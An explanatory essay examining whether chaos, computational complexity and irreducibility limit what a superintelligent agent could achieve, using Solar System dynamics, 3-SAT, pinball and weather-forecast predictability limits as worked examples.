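# Do chaos, computational complexity and irreducibility limit what greater intelligence can achieve?

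## The claim that chaos and computational hardness limit intelligence

Some writers draw on mathematics and physics to dispute a common assumption in arguments about the future of artificial intelligence, that a much more intelligent agent would also be much more powerful. Their claim concerns the returns to intelligence, meaning how much better an agent achieves its goals when its cognitive ability or computing power increases. Every task has a ceiling, the best performance that any agent could reach within the laws of physics. The headroom is the gap between that ceiling and what people achieve today. The sceptics hold that many important tasks have little headroom, and that a cleverer machine design will not increase it.

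Proponents argue that to achieve a goal, an agent must predict the results of its actions, find a good option among a vast number, or both. Some of these tasks are impossible for any agent, they say, so where success depends on them, no agent can perform well, however intelligent. Serious science supports the premise that such impossible tasks exist. How often success depends on them is much less clear, and most of the dispute is about that.

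### Laplace's intelligence and the reply from chaos

The opposite view is two centuries old. In *Essay on probabilities*, developed from a lecture of 1795, the French mathematician Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every body at one instant, and that could analyse all of it. For such a mind "the future, as the past, would be present in its eyes". He saw a faint version of this ability in astronomy, where Alexis Clairaut had predicted the return of Halley's comet by allowing for the pull of Jupiter and Saturn. Laplace thought that the path of a single molecule of air is as regular as a planet's orbit, and that it looks different only because of human ignorance. If he was right, more intelligence would always bring more foresight.

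In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) define a superintelligence as an agent with arbitrarily high cognitive ability, memory and computing power, constrained only by physical law. Any limit on such an agent also applies to every less capable one. They leave open whether the universe is deterministic, but argue that even if exact knowledge of the present would give exact knowledge of the future, approximate knowledge of the present may not give even approximate knowledge of the future. This happens in chaotic systems, which are deterministic systems where small differences in the starting state grow exponentially. Heninger (2023) estimates that in pinball the error grows about fivefold with each bounce.

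Knowledge of a system is always approximate because instruments have finite precision, computers round their numbers, and outside forces disturb the modelled system. A better agent could reduce much of this uncertainty. Heninger and Johnson base their case for a ceiling on the thermal and quantum uncertainty at the scale of atoms, which such an agent could not reduce and which chaos amplifies until it is large enough to see.

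How long that takes follows from a short calculation. Suppose a forecaster's initial error is δ. In a chaotic system it grows on average like δ multiplied by e^(λt), where t is time and λ is the Lyapunov exponent, the average exponential rate at which nearby paths of the system separate. If Δ is the largest error the forecaster can tolerate, the forecast stays useful until

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

When Δ is as large as the system's own ordinary variation, T is the prediction horizon, after which a forecast is no better than the long-run average. In *Complexity Characterization of Dynamical Systems Through Predictability*, Cecconi, Falcioni and Vulpiani stress that T depends only weakly on the errors, because they enter through a logarithm. T depends mainly on the exponent λ, which is a property of the system that a forecaster cannot change by thinking harder.

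The Solar System, Laplace's own example, is chaotic. According to *Is the Solar System stable?* (Laskar, 2012), errors in the planets' positions grow about tenfold every 10 million years. An error of 15 metres in the Earth's position today grows to 150 million kilometres, the Earth's distance from the Sun, after 100 million years. Measuring ten times more precisely, to 1.5 metres, delays an error of that size by only 10 million years, and each further tenfold improvement adds another 10 million. Delaying it from 100 million to 200 million years would require an initial error no larger than 1.5 nanometres, the width of a few atoms.

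### Hard caps and diminishing returns

Under diminishing returns, improvement remains possible but each step takes more effort than the last, while a hard cap allows no further improvement. In the planetary example, returns diminish steeply from the start and a cap comes later. Predicting 300 million years ahead would require knowing the Earth's position to about a ten-thousandth of the width of a proton. If the position can't be known more precisely than the width of an atom, predictions can reach at most roughly 212 million years ahead, even with perfect knowledge of everything else in the Solar System.

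That is still more than twice the horizon an error of 15 metres allows. Even with diminishing returns, forecasts can have a good deal of room to improve, and whether the improvement is worth the effort depends on what the forecast is for. Heninger and Johnson infer diminishing returns from the proof that a system is chaotic, then infer from the lack of better predictions that intelligence becomes "much less useful". The first inference is sound for detailed forecasts, but the second needs a premise about what the agent is trying to do.

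They also concede that the average behaviour of a chaotic system is often predictable even when its detailed course is not. In Laskar's field, for example, a computed path of the planets beyond 100 million years is only one of many possible paths, but by computing many of them astronomers have learned that collisions or ejections could happen within 5 billion years. But in some systems the statistics also drift unpredictably, and in others a tiny difference at the start determines which of several quite different regimes the system settles into. In such systems an agent may be unable to predict even the averages, though it might still find patterns that people have missed.

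### Hard computations and processes without shortcuts

Chaos defeats an agent that lacks information. Computational hardness can defeat one that has all the information it needs and not enough time.

Computer scientists measure a problem's difficulty by how the number of steps needed to solve it grows with the size of the input. They call a method efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning its steps grow no faster than some fixed power of the input size, such as the square or cube. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that such methods can solve. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose yes-answers a computer can check in polynomial time when given suitable evidence.

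The standard example is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether true-or-false values can satisfy a list of conditions that each involve at most three variables. 许 (2026), in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, a report in a Chinese science newspaper, describes it with switches. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and is met if at least one switch is in its named position. The problem is to decide whether any setting of all the switches meets every rule. Checking a proposed setting is easy, because each rule can be checked in turn. Finding one by trial is much harder, because ten switches allow about a thousand settings and a few hundred allow more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

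3-SAT is also NP-hard, meaning that it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so a polynomial-time method for it would give one for all of them. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists (P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved it. In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted a stronger conjecture, that solving 3-SAT takes exponential time, but left P versus NP open. A proof that P ≠ NP would have to rule out every possible polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT, including those nobody has thought of. A commenter on the blog Computational Complexity (2026) observed that this can't be the whole difficulty, because the classic proof that no program can decide whether an arbitrary program will halt is short, yet it also rules out infinitely many algorithms.

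Unlike the limit set by chaos, this one rests on a conjecture, though a widely held one. It also concerns exact answers to the hardest inputs of each size. If the conjecture is true, the limit probably applies to more than ordinary computers. Aaronson (2005), in *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality*, reviewed proposals for getting around it by physical means, from soap bubbles and folding proteins to quantum computers and time travel, and did not believe that any of them would solve the hardest problems in NP efficiently.

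The remaining source of limits is computational irreducibility, an idea associated with the physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram. Some processes are irreducible, meaning that their outcome cannot be found substantially faster than by carrying out their steps. This can be true even if the agent knows the starting state perfectly and each step is trivial to compute. The agent can then gain an advantage only by running the steps on a faster machine.

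### From a ceiling to "little advantage over people"

Limits on the best possible agent don't show how people compare with machines, because people could be close to those limits or far below them. Readers who discussed Heninger and Johnson's essay on the forum LessWrong, under the title *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, complained that it conflated the two issues. One wrote that an AI that did the work of trillions of smart people at a hundred times human speed would not be omniscient, but would show that there is ample room to improve on human performance. Heninger and Johnson accept that many tasks leave plenty of such room.

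The stronger conclusion, that superhuman AI would have little advantage, therefore also depends on the claim that people are already near the limit of what intelligence can achieve. The economist Noah Smith collects several versions of this claim in his newsletter Noahpinion (2026). François Chollet, who designs tests of AI ability, compares raising intelligence to making a ball rounder, where further polishing changes little once the ball is nearly a sphere. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that in many areas the remaining error comes from randomness in the events themselves, and that trained people already come close to the limit this sets.

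Arguments from computational hardness, such as a well-known one by the writer Ramez Naam, reach the same conclusion in more steps. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, a reply by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, lists the steps such an argument needs: most tasks that matter are NP-hard or harder; agents can solve such tasks only at small sizes; the best agent will therefore manage only slightly larger ones; slightly larger problems bring slightly larger rewards; and slightly larger rewards make little difference in the long run. Complexity theory bears on the first two steps. The other three are claims about the world, and they look weak in a contest, where a small edge can decide who wins. Gwern also quotes Aaronson's point that P ≠ NP would plausibly limit brains as much as computers. To outdo people, machines would need only imperfect methods that are better than the ones we evolved. Aaronson suggests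 in *My responses to GASARCH's P vs. NP poll* that mathematicians already get by with imperfect methods, since they have useful rules of thumb and seldom care about arbitrary questions.

The strong form of the claim would also apply to people. If a superintelligence could achieve little because chaos is common and planning requires prediction, then people could achieve little for the same reasons, but they have achieved a lot. According to *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, the sceptic can reply that people have already found most of the world's regularities. That is possible, but chaos theory gives no reason to think so, and Smith's own essay opens with AI disproving the Jacobian conjecture, which mathematicians had failed to settle for 87 years. In mathematics, at least, there was more to find. Smith adds that machines could bring large gains even if no single one reasons much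 better than a person, because owners can run many copies at once and because computers may pick out regularities too diffuse for any human to hold in mind.

Some limits on what intelligence can achieve have nothing to do with chaos or computation. Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence* takes up a question from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, about how much extra intelligence helps with a given endeavour. It might help a great deal with curing cancer but not much with reforming American healthcare, because the political will is missing.

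### Predicting and steering

Heninger and Johnson deliberately concentrate on prediction, where they expect a superintelligence to have an unusually large advantage. But agents mostly want to bring about outcomes, which is often a different task from predicting them. Steering means bringing about a chosen outcome by acting, observing and correcting. For example, a thermostat can keep a house warm without a weather forecast by turning on the heating whenever the temperature drops.

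*More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, divides the work of intelligence into prediction and steering. Good predictors tend to agree because they are predicting the same reality, while skilled steerers can pursue entirely different goals. Prediction also depends on steering, since learning how the world works takes experiments, which require planning. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects to calling both abilities "intelligence". It argues that an economist can understand markets without directing them, and that steering requires feedback, memory, persistent goals and some means of acting. The objection is fair, since good prediction does not guarantee control, but the same distinction means that a proof that prediction fails does not by itself show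 that control fails.

Steering still requires some prediction. An agent has to foresee roughly what its next push will do until it can observe the system again, but it doesn't need a long forecast. Cecconi and colleagues calculate that tracking a simple chaotic system to a fixed tolerance takes λ/ln 2 bits of new information per unit of time, where λ is the rate at which errors grow. At the Solar System's rate, this is about a third of a bit per million years for each direction in which errors grow that fast. That amounts to about one more decimal digit every ten million years, whereas a single long forecast needs all its digits at the start.

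Sensitivity can even help an agent control a system, because small changes can have large effects. To study whether Mercury could hit Venus, Laskar took a computed path of the planets, made copies that differed by 15 metres, and ran them for up to 500 million years. He kept the copy in which Mercury's orbit became most elongated and repeated the procedure. After thirteen rounds, covering less than 3.5 billion years, the orbit was elongated enough to allow a collision. Laskar chose each copy after seeing its outcome. A real agent couldn't do that over such spans and would have to correct far more often. The same procedure produced no collisions when he applied it to Venus, the Earth and Mars.

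The LessWrong commenters also argued that an agent that loses contact with a chaotic system soon loses control of it, and that other agents who observe and correct the system faster can undo the first agent's changes. Others in the same discussion thought that a sensible planner would avoid many of these difficulties by choosing plans that do not depend on unpredictable events.

Anyone who argues from chaos or NP-hardness that greater intelligence would not help with a given task has to state exactly what is proved impossible, and whether it is impossible for today's forecasters, for any computer, or for anything that obeys physics. They also have to state the assumptions, which may concern the precision of measurements, the choice of inputs or an unproved conjecture. Finally, they have to show that the goal requires what has been proved impossible. For example, a player may be able to keep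 a pinball in play without the prediction needed to bet on where it will be after twelve bounces.

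## Pinball: how atomic errors defeat prediction within a few bounces

In a pinball machine, the player launches a steel ball onto a sloping table full of obstacles and uses two small bats, called flippers, to stop it rolling out at the bottom. In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) uses the game to argue that chaos limits the skill of any agent, however intelligent. The argument is a good first case because the mathematics is short and because some people play pinball much better than others, so readers can compare the calculation with what good players do.

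### Three disks and one launch

Heninger considers only the three round disks near the top of the machine. The disks have radius R and form an equilateral triangle, with a gap of at least L between any two. The board is flat and frictionless and the collisions are perfectly elastic, so the ball moves at constant speed and turns only when it hits a disk. The player launches the ball once and tries to make it bounce among the disks for as long as possible.

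Suppose the ball approaches a disk along a line that passes at a distance b from the disk's centre. If b is zero, the collision is head-on. Otherwise the ball strikes the surface at an angle θ away from head-on, where

b = R sin θ.

The ball leaves at the same angle on the other side, so its outgoing path makes an angle of 2θ with its incoming one.

Now launch a second ball parallel to the first but shifted sideways by a tiny distance db. It hits the disk at a slightly different place, where the angle differs by dθ = db/(R cos θ). After the bounce the directions of the two balls differ by 2dθ. They have to travel at least L to reach another disk, and by then the distance between them is at least

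2L dθ = (2L/R)(db/cos θ) ≥ (2L/R) db,

because cos θ is never greater than 1. Each bounce therefore multiplies the error by at least 2L/R, and N bounces multiply it by at least (2L/R)^N. The curve of the disk is responsible. A flat wall would send the two balls off in parallel, still db apart.

Heninger takes R = 2 cm and L = 5 cm, so the error grows by a factor of 5 with each bounce. If the launch is wrong by 10⁻¹⁰ m, roughly the diameter of an atom, the error is 0.04 mm after eight bounces. After twelve it is 2.4 cm, more than the radius of a disk, so a ball predicted to hit the centre of the next disk misses it completely. A ball might last longer by luck, but nobody could arrange that with this launch precision.

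Twelve bounces is a rough estimate. Heninger leaves out the distance between the balls before each bounce and the fact that, from the second bounce onwards, they are already moving apart when they arrive. Including both raises the minimum growth factor to about 6.9 per bounce, and the error then reaches 2 cm after ten bounces. He also treats the ball as a point. A real pinball is about 2.7 cm across, which in effect widens the disks and narrows the gaps. This lowers the minimum growth factor to about 3 per bounce and raises the limit to about 18 bounces. The error still grows exponentially with either correction, and the simple factor of 5 is good enough for what follows.

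### Whether twelve bounces is a limit in principle

Heninger holds that twelve bounces is more than a practical limit, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle makes it impossible to place the ball more precisely than the width of an atom. Trying to place it more precisely, he writes, would make its velocity more uncertain, and its motion would become unpredictable after a similar number of collisions.

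The uncertainty principle hardly limits predictions about an object as heavy as a pinball. If the position of an object of mass m is uncertain by δ, its velocity is uncertain by at least ħ/(2mδ), where ħ is a constant, about 10⁻³⁴ in standard units. This minimum shrinks as mass increases, so the trade-off matters far more for an electron than for a steel ball. A standard pinball weighs about 80 g. If its position is uncertain by 10⁻¹⁰ m, roughly the size of an atom, its velocity must be uncertain by at least about 7 × 10⁻²⁴ m per second. Over one second, that minimum adds less than a ten-trillionth of the initial position error. An agent could therefore aim the ball much more precisely than the width of an atom before the trade-off mattered.

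The width of an atom doesn't limit how precisely a ball can be located, because the position that matters here is that of the ball's centre of mass, which is an average over nearly 10²⁴ atoms. LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory, detects movements of its 40 kg mirrors that are far smaller than a proton. That is much easier than measuring where a ball is relative to a disk, because LIGO measures only tiny changes in position, and engineers have isolated its mirrors with great care.

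The real quantum limit comes where a narrower position would make the velocity so uncertain that the ball drifted by as much as the aim had gained. For a flight lasting a time t, this happens at about

δ ≈ √(ħt/m).

An 80 g ball moving at a metre per second bounces about 20 times in one second. For a ball followed that long, the error δ is 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ m, about a fiftieth of the width of a proton. If this error grows fivefold with each bounce, it reaches the size of a disk after about 21 bounces.

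So Heninger's number is too low by about nine bounces, even on his own idealised table. His broader point is sounder, because the agent has to launch the ball nearly three million times more precisely to gain those nine bounces. The number of predictable bounces grows with the logarithm of the launch precision, as time does in the formula for the prediction horizon.

| Error in the launch | Bounces before the error reaches about 2 cm |
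|---|---|
| 0.1 mm | 3 |
| 0.001 mm | 6 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ m, the width of an atom | 12 |
| 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ m, the quantum limit for an 80 g ball | 21 |

Someone who can aim to a tenth of a millimetre still has a good deal of room to improve, since the limit is seven times as many bounces as they can predict. But every tenfold improvement in precision adds only about 1.4 bounces, and very little of the improvement comes from thinking, because the geometry is simple enough to do with a ruler and compass. Two agents with the same imprecise measurements of the launch will make about the same forecast, even if one is far more intelligent. To predict further, the more intelligent agent has to build a sharper camera or a smoother disk, and Heninger accepts that a superintelligence might out-predict people after eight bounces this way.

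On a real machine, thermal noise, which Heninger and Johnson also mention, would ruin the forecast before quantum mechanics did. Air molecules strike the ball at random, and the atoms in the surfaces of the disks vibrate. An agent could remove some of this noise by pumping out the air and cooling the table, but this would extend the forecast by only a few bounces.

A full quantum calculation would not predict the ball's path either. In an appendix, Heninger describes the ball as a wave packet, a small cloud of possible positions. The centre of the packet follows the path that ordinary mechanics predicts, while its width grows at the same rate as the error in the ordinary calculation. Once the packet has spread across the machine, there is some chance of finding the ball almost anywhere. Heninger doesn't work this out in detail, and he says he had trouble finding a source that proves the growth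 rate, though he and others who know the field think it obvious. If he is right about the rate, starting with a narrower packet only delays the spreading, in line with the 21 bounces above.

### How experts play

Heninger asks why some people are so much better at pinball than others if the game is so unpredictable. He watched professionals and found that they try to keep the ball away from the parts of the table where its motion is chaotic. They catch the ball with a flipper, then aim it carefully at a ramp that scores a lot of points and brings it back to the flippers.

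This works because friction and soft collisions on a real table can erase errors, which only grow on Heninger's frictionless board. When a player traps the ball on a raised flipper, it comes to rest in nearly the same spot whatever route it took, so the errors from its earlier bounces disappear. A ramp has a similar effect, because any shot that enters it with enough speed follows the same track to the same exit. The player only has to foresee one shot at a time, to within the width of the entrance. Heninger reasons that a real game must be harder to predict than his simplified one because it is more complicated. That is probably true among the bumpers, the obstacles that knock the ball around, but at the flippers the extra complications make the game easier to predict.

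Professional pinball players perform consistently well by keeping the ball where they can predict it. The evidence better fits the view that this is what skill at pinball consists of, and that a limit on predicting the ball among the bumpers doesn't limit the score. Heninger instead takes expert play as evidence that skill is capped, because players who can't predict the ball can't plan a strategy that does consistently well. But professionals do play consistently well, and they would play the same way whether the limit among the bumpers were four bounces or four hundred.

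Suppose a player makes the ramp shot with probability p each time, and the first miss ends the run. The player then averages p/(1 − p) successful shots before missing. A player who makes 90 per cent of shots averages 9 in a row, one who makes 99 per cent averages 99, and one who makes 99.9 per cent averages 999. Cutting the misses tenfold therefore makes the run roughly ten times longer, although the last few misses may be very hard to eliminate, and in a real game a miss often leaves the ball in play. By contrast, launching the ball ten times more precisely at the disks adds only a bounce or two.

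A machine may still be unable to play much better than the best humans. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson distinguish tasks that people already do almost perfectly, such as tic-tac-toe, from tasks so hard that nobody can do them well. Both leave little room to outperform people. If a professional can repeat the ramp shot until exhausted, then pinball is closer to tic-tac-toe, and a machine would win mainly by not getting tired. That would support the sceptics' conclusion about pinball, but for a reason unrelated to chaos.

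Pinball designers also influence how chaotic the game is. Heninger calls expert pinball "a pretty boring game" and notes that some ramps release extra balls after a few uses, which he guesses is the designers' way of bringing the chaos back. In a thread about his essay on the forum Pinball Nirvana, opened by the user centaur, players trace the bumpers to the years when pinball was a gambling game. One writes that bumpers began as a way to randomise the ball's path and, some time after the flipper was invented, became a lure for novices.

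Skill would still matter if a designer put all the points among the bumpers. An expert could catch the ball whenever it came down and send it back up, collecting the average score per visit without predicting what happens on any single visit. To cap the score, the designer would have to make the ball leave the bumpers on paths that neither flipper could reach.

### Plans that need no impossible forecast

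When Heninger and Johnson's essay appeared on the forum LessWrong, one reader offered as a general model the expert pinball player, who keeps the ball where the next action can keep it under control. The reader added that people deal with the weather similarly, by forecasting it as well as they can and also finding ways to cope with whatever comes. A roof, for example, is useful in both rain and sun. In pinball, the equivalent would be plugging the gap between the flippers so that the ball stays on the table whatever the bumpers do. That breaks the rules of the game, but an agent limited only by physics doesn't have to follow them.

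Another reader in the discussion applied the idea to an oracle, an AI that only answers questions and can't act. Limits on prediction seem to constrain an oracle most, because it can't correct the course of events as they unfold. The reader replied that its owners would ask it for workable plans rather than impossible predictions.

These replies are right that an unpredictable environment need not make an agent ineffective. An agent choosing between a door to a hopelessly chaotic room and a door to a prize can take the prize without learning anything about the room. But an agent that has to bet on where a ball will be after 30 bounces among the disks, and may not touch the ball or the table, cannot avoid the forecast, because forecasting is the task. Many real goals presumably lie in between, with safe routes that are slower, use more resources or are less rewarding than the route through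 the chaos. Neither reader estimates how often a good safe route exists or how much an agent gives up by taking it. Nor do they explain how the planner can recognise in advance which steps are unpredictable, which can itself be difficult.

A related reply is that most purposes need only a rough forecast. An error of 2 cm makes a forecast useless to someone who has to hit the next disk, but it doesn't matter to a player who only wants to know whether the ball will soon come back down a sloping table, which it nearly always will. If rough forecasts are often good enough, an agent can get very far without the impossible ones. This seems plausible, since engineers and doctors rely on rough forecasts every day, but it is an empirical claim, and the pinball calculation is not evidence for or against it.

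Pinball also illustrates the objection that the argument from chaos proves too much, because it would also rule out human achievement. A person who aims to within a tenth of a millimetre can predict about three bounces, far fewer than the ideal limit, yet people have become very good at pinball.

The sceptic's answer, that people have already found most of the regularities, could well be true of a pinball table, because it has only a few ramps and the players know them all. It is much harder to defend for the world as a whole. The sceptic would have to leave room for the large advances that people still expect to make themselves, and also rule out every way of going around a chaotic system or altering it. Nobody has done this. But this objection to the sceptic gives no positive reason to think that many regularities remain, and their number could differ widely from one field to the next.

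## Weather forecasts and the two-week limit

On Heninger's pinball table, each bounce multiplies an error by at least a fixed factor, so a more precise launch always makes a few more bounces predictable. More precise measurements may not keep extending weather forecasts in the same way. Meteorologists commonly hold that nobody can forecast the weather of a particular day more than about two weeks ahead, and the usual explanation implies that even near-perfect measurements would add little to that. If this is right, weather forecasting has a hard cap not far beyond the nine or ten days that good forecasts already reach. But the two-week figure and the argument for a cap have different origins, and nobody has proved that the cap exists.

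### Where the two weeks came from

The theory began with the American meteorologist Edward Lorenz, whose paper *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow* (1963) studied simplified equations for a fluid driven by heating and slowed by friction. The speeds and temperatures in such a fluid stay within bounds, so it must eventually come back very close to an earlier state. If small differences stayed small, it would then closely follow its earlier course and keep repeating it. A fluid that never settles into repetition must therefore be unstable, meaning that two almost identical states can develop into very different ones. To check that such fluids are possible, Lorenz ran a convection model with only three variables on a computer, and its solution wandered irregularly without repeating.

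Lorenz concluded that forecasts of the sufficiently distant future are impossible "by any method" unless the forecaster knows the present exactly. This limit applies even to a superintelligence. His conclusion assumes that the atmosphere never repeats itself, which he admitted was not mathematically certain because people have observed it for only a finite time. He also gave no figure for how far ahead forecasting becomes impossible, which he thought could be "a few days or a few centuries".

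To find the number, he suggested running a realistic model twice from nearly the same starting state and timing how long the two runs took to separate. In 1966 an American panel that included the meteorologist Jule Charney reported on experiments of this kind with the global models of the day. The panel put the limit at about two weeks in winter and somewhat longer in summer. *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* (Shen, Pielke and colleagues, 2024) traces the two-week figure to a model by Yale Mintz and Akio Arakawa, in which errors doubled about every five days. At that rate, an error that starts at an eighth of its full size reaches full size after three doublings, or about fifteen days.

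Other experiments from those years gave different results. In one model, errors doubled every six or seven days once the flow had become irregular. In one set of runs, all predictability in the Northern Hemisphere disappeared after 19, 26 or 29 days, depending on the kind of error the panel had introduced. By the time of a conference in 1974, newer models tended to give a doubling time of two to four days, according to Lorenz's *Climatic Predictability* (1975). Shen and colleagues compare the two-week limit to Moore's law, the observation that computer chips improve at a steady pace. They regard both as reasonable extrapolations from limited evidence rather than fundamental physics.

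If errors always take five days to double, starting data a thousand times more accurate would extend forecasts by about fifty days. A fixed doubling time therefore sets no upper limit on how far ahead forecasts can reach, just as a fixed growth factor sets none in pinball. On this reckoning, the two-week limit applied only to the measurement errors the panel had in mind.

### Faster errors at smaller scales

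Lorenz (1969), in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, proposed that in some fluids two slightly different states become as different as two randomly chosen ones within a fixed time, however small the initial difference. This would cap how far ahead anyone could forecast. In his model of such a fluid, forecasters could predict motions the size of a cumulus cloud for about an hour, ordinary weather systems for a few days, and the largest patterns for a few weeks.

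In his 1975 account of the mechanism, a forecaster measures all the large weather patterns perfectly but can't see every cloud. Errors in the small motions reach their full size within a fraction of a day. The small motions affect the larger ones, so after a day or so the large patterns contain errors of about one degree in temperature and one metre per second in wind. Those errors then double every three days, as if the forecaster had made them at the start. To delay them, the forecaster has to measure the clouds too, and then the gusts inside the clouds. Errors grow faster at each smaller scale, so each extra layer of detail delays them by less.

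Backreaction's *The Real Butterfly Effect* (2020), a blog post by the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder, illustrates this with round numbers. Suppose a network of weather stations supports forecasts for 5 days, a finer network adds 2.5 days, a still finer one adds 1.25, and so on. After five refinements the forecast reaches 9.8 days. All the refinements that could ever follow would add less than four more hours, because the series

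5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … = 5/(1 − ½)

never exceeds 10 days.

Turbulence theory suggests a value for the ratio in a real fluid. An error in one eddy spreads to eddies twice as large in roughly the time the first eddy takes to turn over once. In ordinary three-dimensional turbulence, an eddy's speed is proportional to the cube root of its size, so its turnover time is proportional to its size to the power 2/3. Halving the size therefore multiplies the turnover time by about 0.63. If the largest eddies account for 5 days, the whole series adds up to 5/(1 − 0.63), or about 13.5 days. *Revisiting Lorenz's and Lilly's Empirical Formulas for Predictability Estimates* (2024) recounts how the meteorologist Douglas Lilly constructed a series of this kind from turnover times.

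The conclusion depends on how much energy the small motions have. If energy falls off steeply enough towards small scales, eddies of every size take the same time to turn over. Each refinement then extends the forecast by as much as the last, so there is no limit on how far ahead forecasts can reach. In *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, Rotunno and Snyder (2008) found limited predictability when energy varies as the −5/3 power of the wavenumber (the number of waves that fit into a given distance), and unlimited predictability when it varies as the −3 power, a steeper distribution. Lorenz emphasised results for the shallower distribution. The steeper one fits large weather systems better, but the shallower one describes atmospheric motions smaller than a few hundred kilometres, so the case for a limit depends on motions at those scales.

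There is some evidence of the pattern in a working forecast model. Brisch and Kantz (2019), in *Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems*, took published measurements of how fast errors of different sizes grew in an American global forecasting system. They found that the growth rate rose as the errors got smaller, roughly as

growth rate = a E^(−β),

where E is the error as a fraction of its full size, a is 0.1 per day and β is 0.63. An error a tenth of full size doubles in about a day and a half at this rate, and one a hundredth of full size in about nine hours. The time an error E₀ takes to reach full size is then

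T = (1 − E₀^β)/(aβ),

which can never exceed 1/(aβ), or 15.9 days.

| Starting error, as a fraction of full size | Horizon if errors always double in three days | Horizon on Brisch and Kantz's fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 10 days | 12.2 days |
| 1/100 | 20 days | 15.0 days |
| 1/1,000 | 30 days | 15.7 days |
| 1/10,000 | 40 days | 15.8 days |
| Shrinking towards zero | No limit | 15.9 days |

If errors had a fixed doubling time, each tenfold improvement in the data would extend the forecast by ten days. On the fitted curve, the first such improvement adds about three days, the next less than one, and the rest almost nothing. However, Brisch and Kantz read their points off another paper's graph, and the cap on forecast range comes from extending the curve to errors much smaller than any the forecast model could represent.

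The curve can't continue all the way to zero in real air, because viscosity smooths out motion at scales of millimetres, leaving no smaller eddies to make errors grow faster. Strictly speaking, better data would therefore always extend the forecast, but errors at that scale double in roughly a second, so each halving of the error would add only about a second. In *The real butterfly effect*, Palmer, Döring and Seregin (2014) therefore claim only an approximate cap, for disturbances that are small compared with weather systems but still large compared with the scale where viscosity smooths out the motion.

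No one has settled whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid motion, imply even this much. The meteorologists Roger Pielke, Bo-Wen Shen and Xubin Zeng argue in Physics Today's *Butterfly effects* that a butterfly could not cause a distant tornado, because friction between molecules would damp such a tiny disturbance before it could grow. Palmer (2024), replying under the same title, calls their model plausible but heuristic and says that no rigorous proof or disproof of the effect exists. He also cites work suggesting that large-scale weather may be sensitive even to the motions of individual molecules.

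Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. The problem is whether smooth flows can break down. Solving it does not by itself determine how fast two nearly identical flows separate, though an Oxford Mathematical Institute notice for a talk by Palmer connects the problem with the butterfly effect.

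### How many days are left to gain

Most modern estimates come from twin experiments. Researchers run a detailed model twice with a tiny difference at the start, treat one run as the real weather and the other as the forecast, and measure how long it takes for the two to differ as much as two random days in the same season. The forecast has a perfect model and nearly perfect starting data, so the result approximates the limit on how far ahead weather can be forecast, provided the simulated atmosphere behaves like the real one.

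*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) summarises the main results. Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated in 2019 that reducing the errors in present-day starting data tenfold would extend skilful forecasts for the mid-latitudes to about 15 days. Falko Judt, in 2018 and 2020, and Tobias Selz, in 2019, used models detailed enough to simulate storm clouds directly, and found that forecast errors stopped growing after about 17 days in the mid-latitudes and more than 20 days in the tropics. Averaging many runs cancels some of the random error and extends detectable skill to about 23 days.

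In 2019, forecasts of daily weather in the mid-latitudes were reliable for nine or ten days, and new technology could add four or five more over the coming decades, according to *Predictability Limit*, Lab Manager's report on Zhang's study. The extra days would be valuable to anyone who has to evacuate a coast or schedule a power grid. But they would require starting data ten times better, an improvement that would add ten days if errors always doubled every three days. Brisch and Kantz cite an estimate that forecasts had improved by about one day per decade over the previous three or four decades. At that pace, adding four or five days would take about half a century. A more capable forecaster might add them much sooner, but would then have little room to improve further.

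All these figures describe large patterns of high and low pressure. Kieu (2024), in *Predictability of Global AI Weather Models*, gives much shorter horizons of one or two days for rainfall from individual storm systems and one to three days for the intensity of a tropical cyclone once it has reached its peak. The two-week limit is also an average. *The ECMWF Ensemble Prediction System* (2018) notes that in some situations errors grow so fast that they ruin a forecast within days. Weather services therefore run an ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting states. If the forecasts diverge early, forecasters know not to trust any single one.

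Durran and Gingrich (2014) examined ensemble forecasts of two winter storms and found that the largest starting errors were at the longest wavelengths. They suggest that errors in large weather patterns often limit regional forecasts more than errors spreading up from the smallest scales. Better measurement and analysis of the large patterns could therefore still improve forecasts, whatever the ultimate limit on their range.

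### Forecasts that networks learn from past weather

A physics-based model calculates the next state of the atmosphere from equations of motion. An AI weather model is a neural network that has learned from past weather how one state follows another. It is usually trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather that European forecasters produced by combining decades of observations with a physics-based model. The network takes the current state of the atmosphere and predicts the state 6 to 24 hours later. Researchers feed that prediction back in to forecast further ahead.

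*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that these networks now outperform the best physics-based models on a wide range of common measures and need far less computing. Forecasting centres have begun to use them in daily operations. A standard test measures the correlation between forecast and actual maps of air pressure about five kilometres up, after subtracting what is normal for the time of year. A forecast counts as skilful while the correlation stays above 0.6. Forecasts from Pangu-Weather, a network built by the Chinese company Huawei, stay above that threshold for 9.3 days. That is close to the nine or ten days that Lab Manager reported for 2019, but the two figures come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the systems. AI has improved forecasts, but it has not extended their useful range by weeks.

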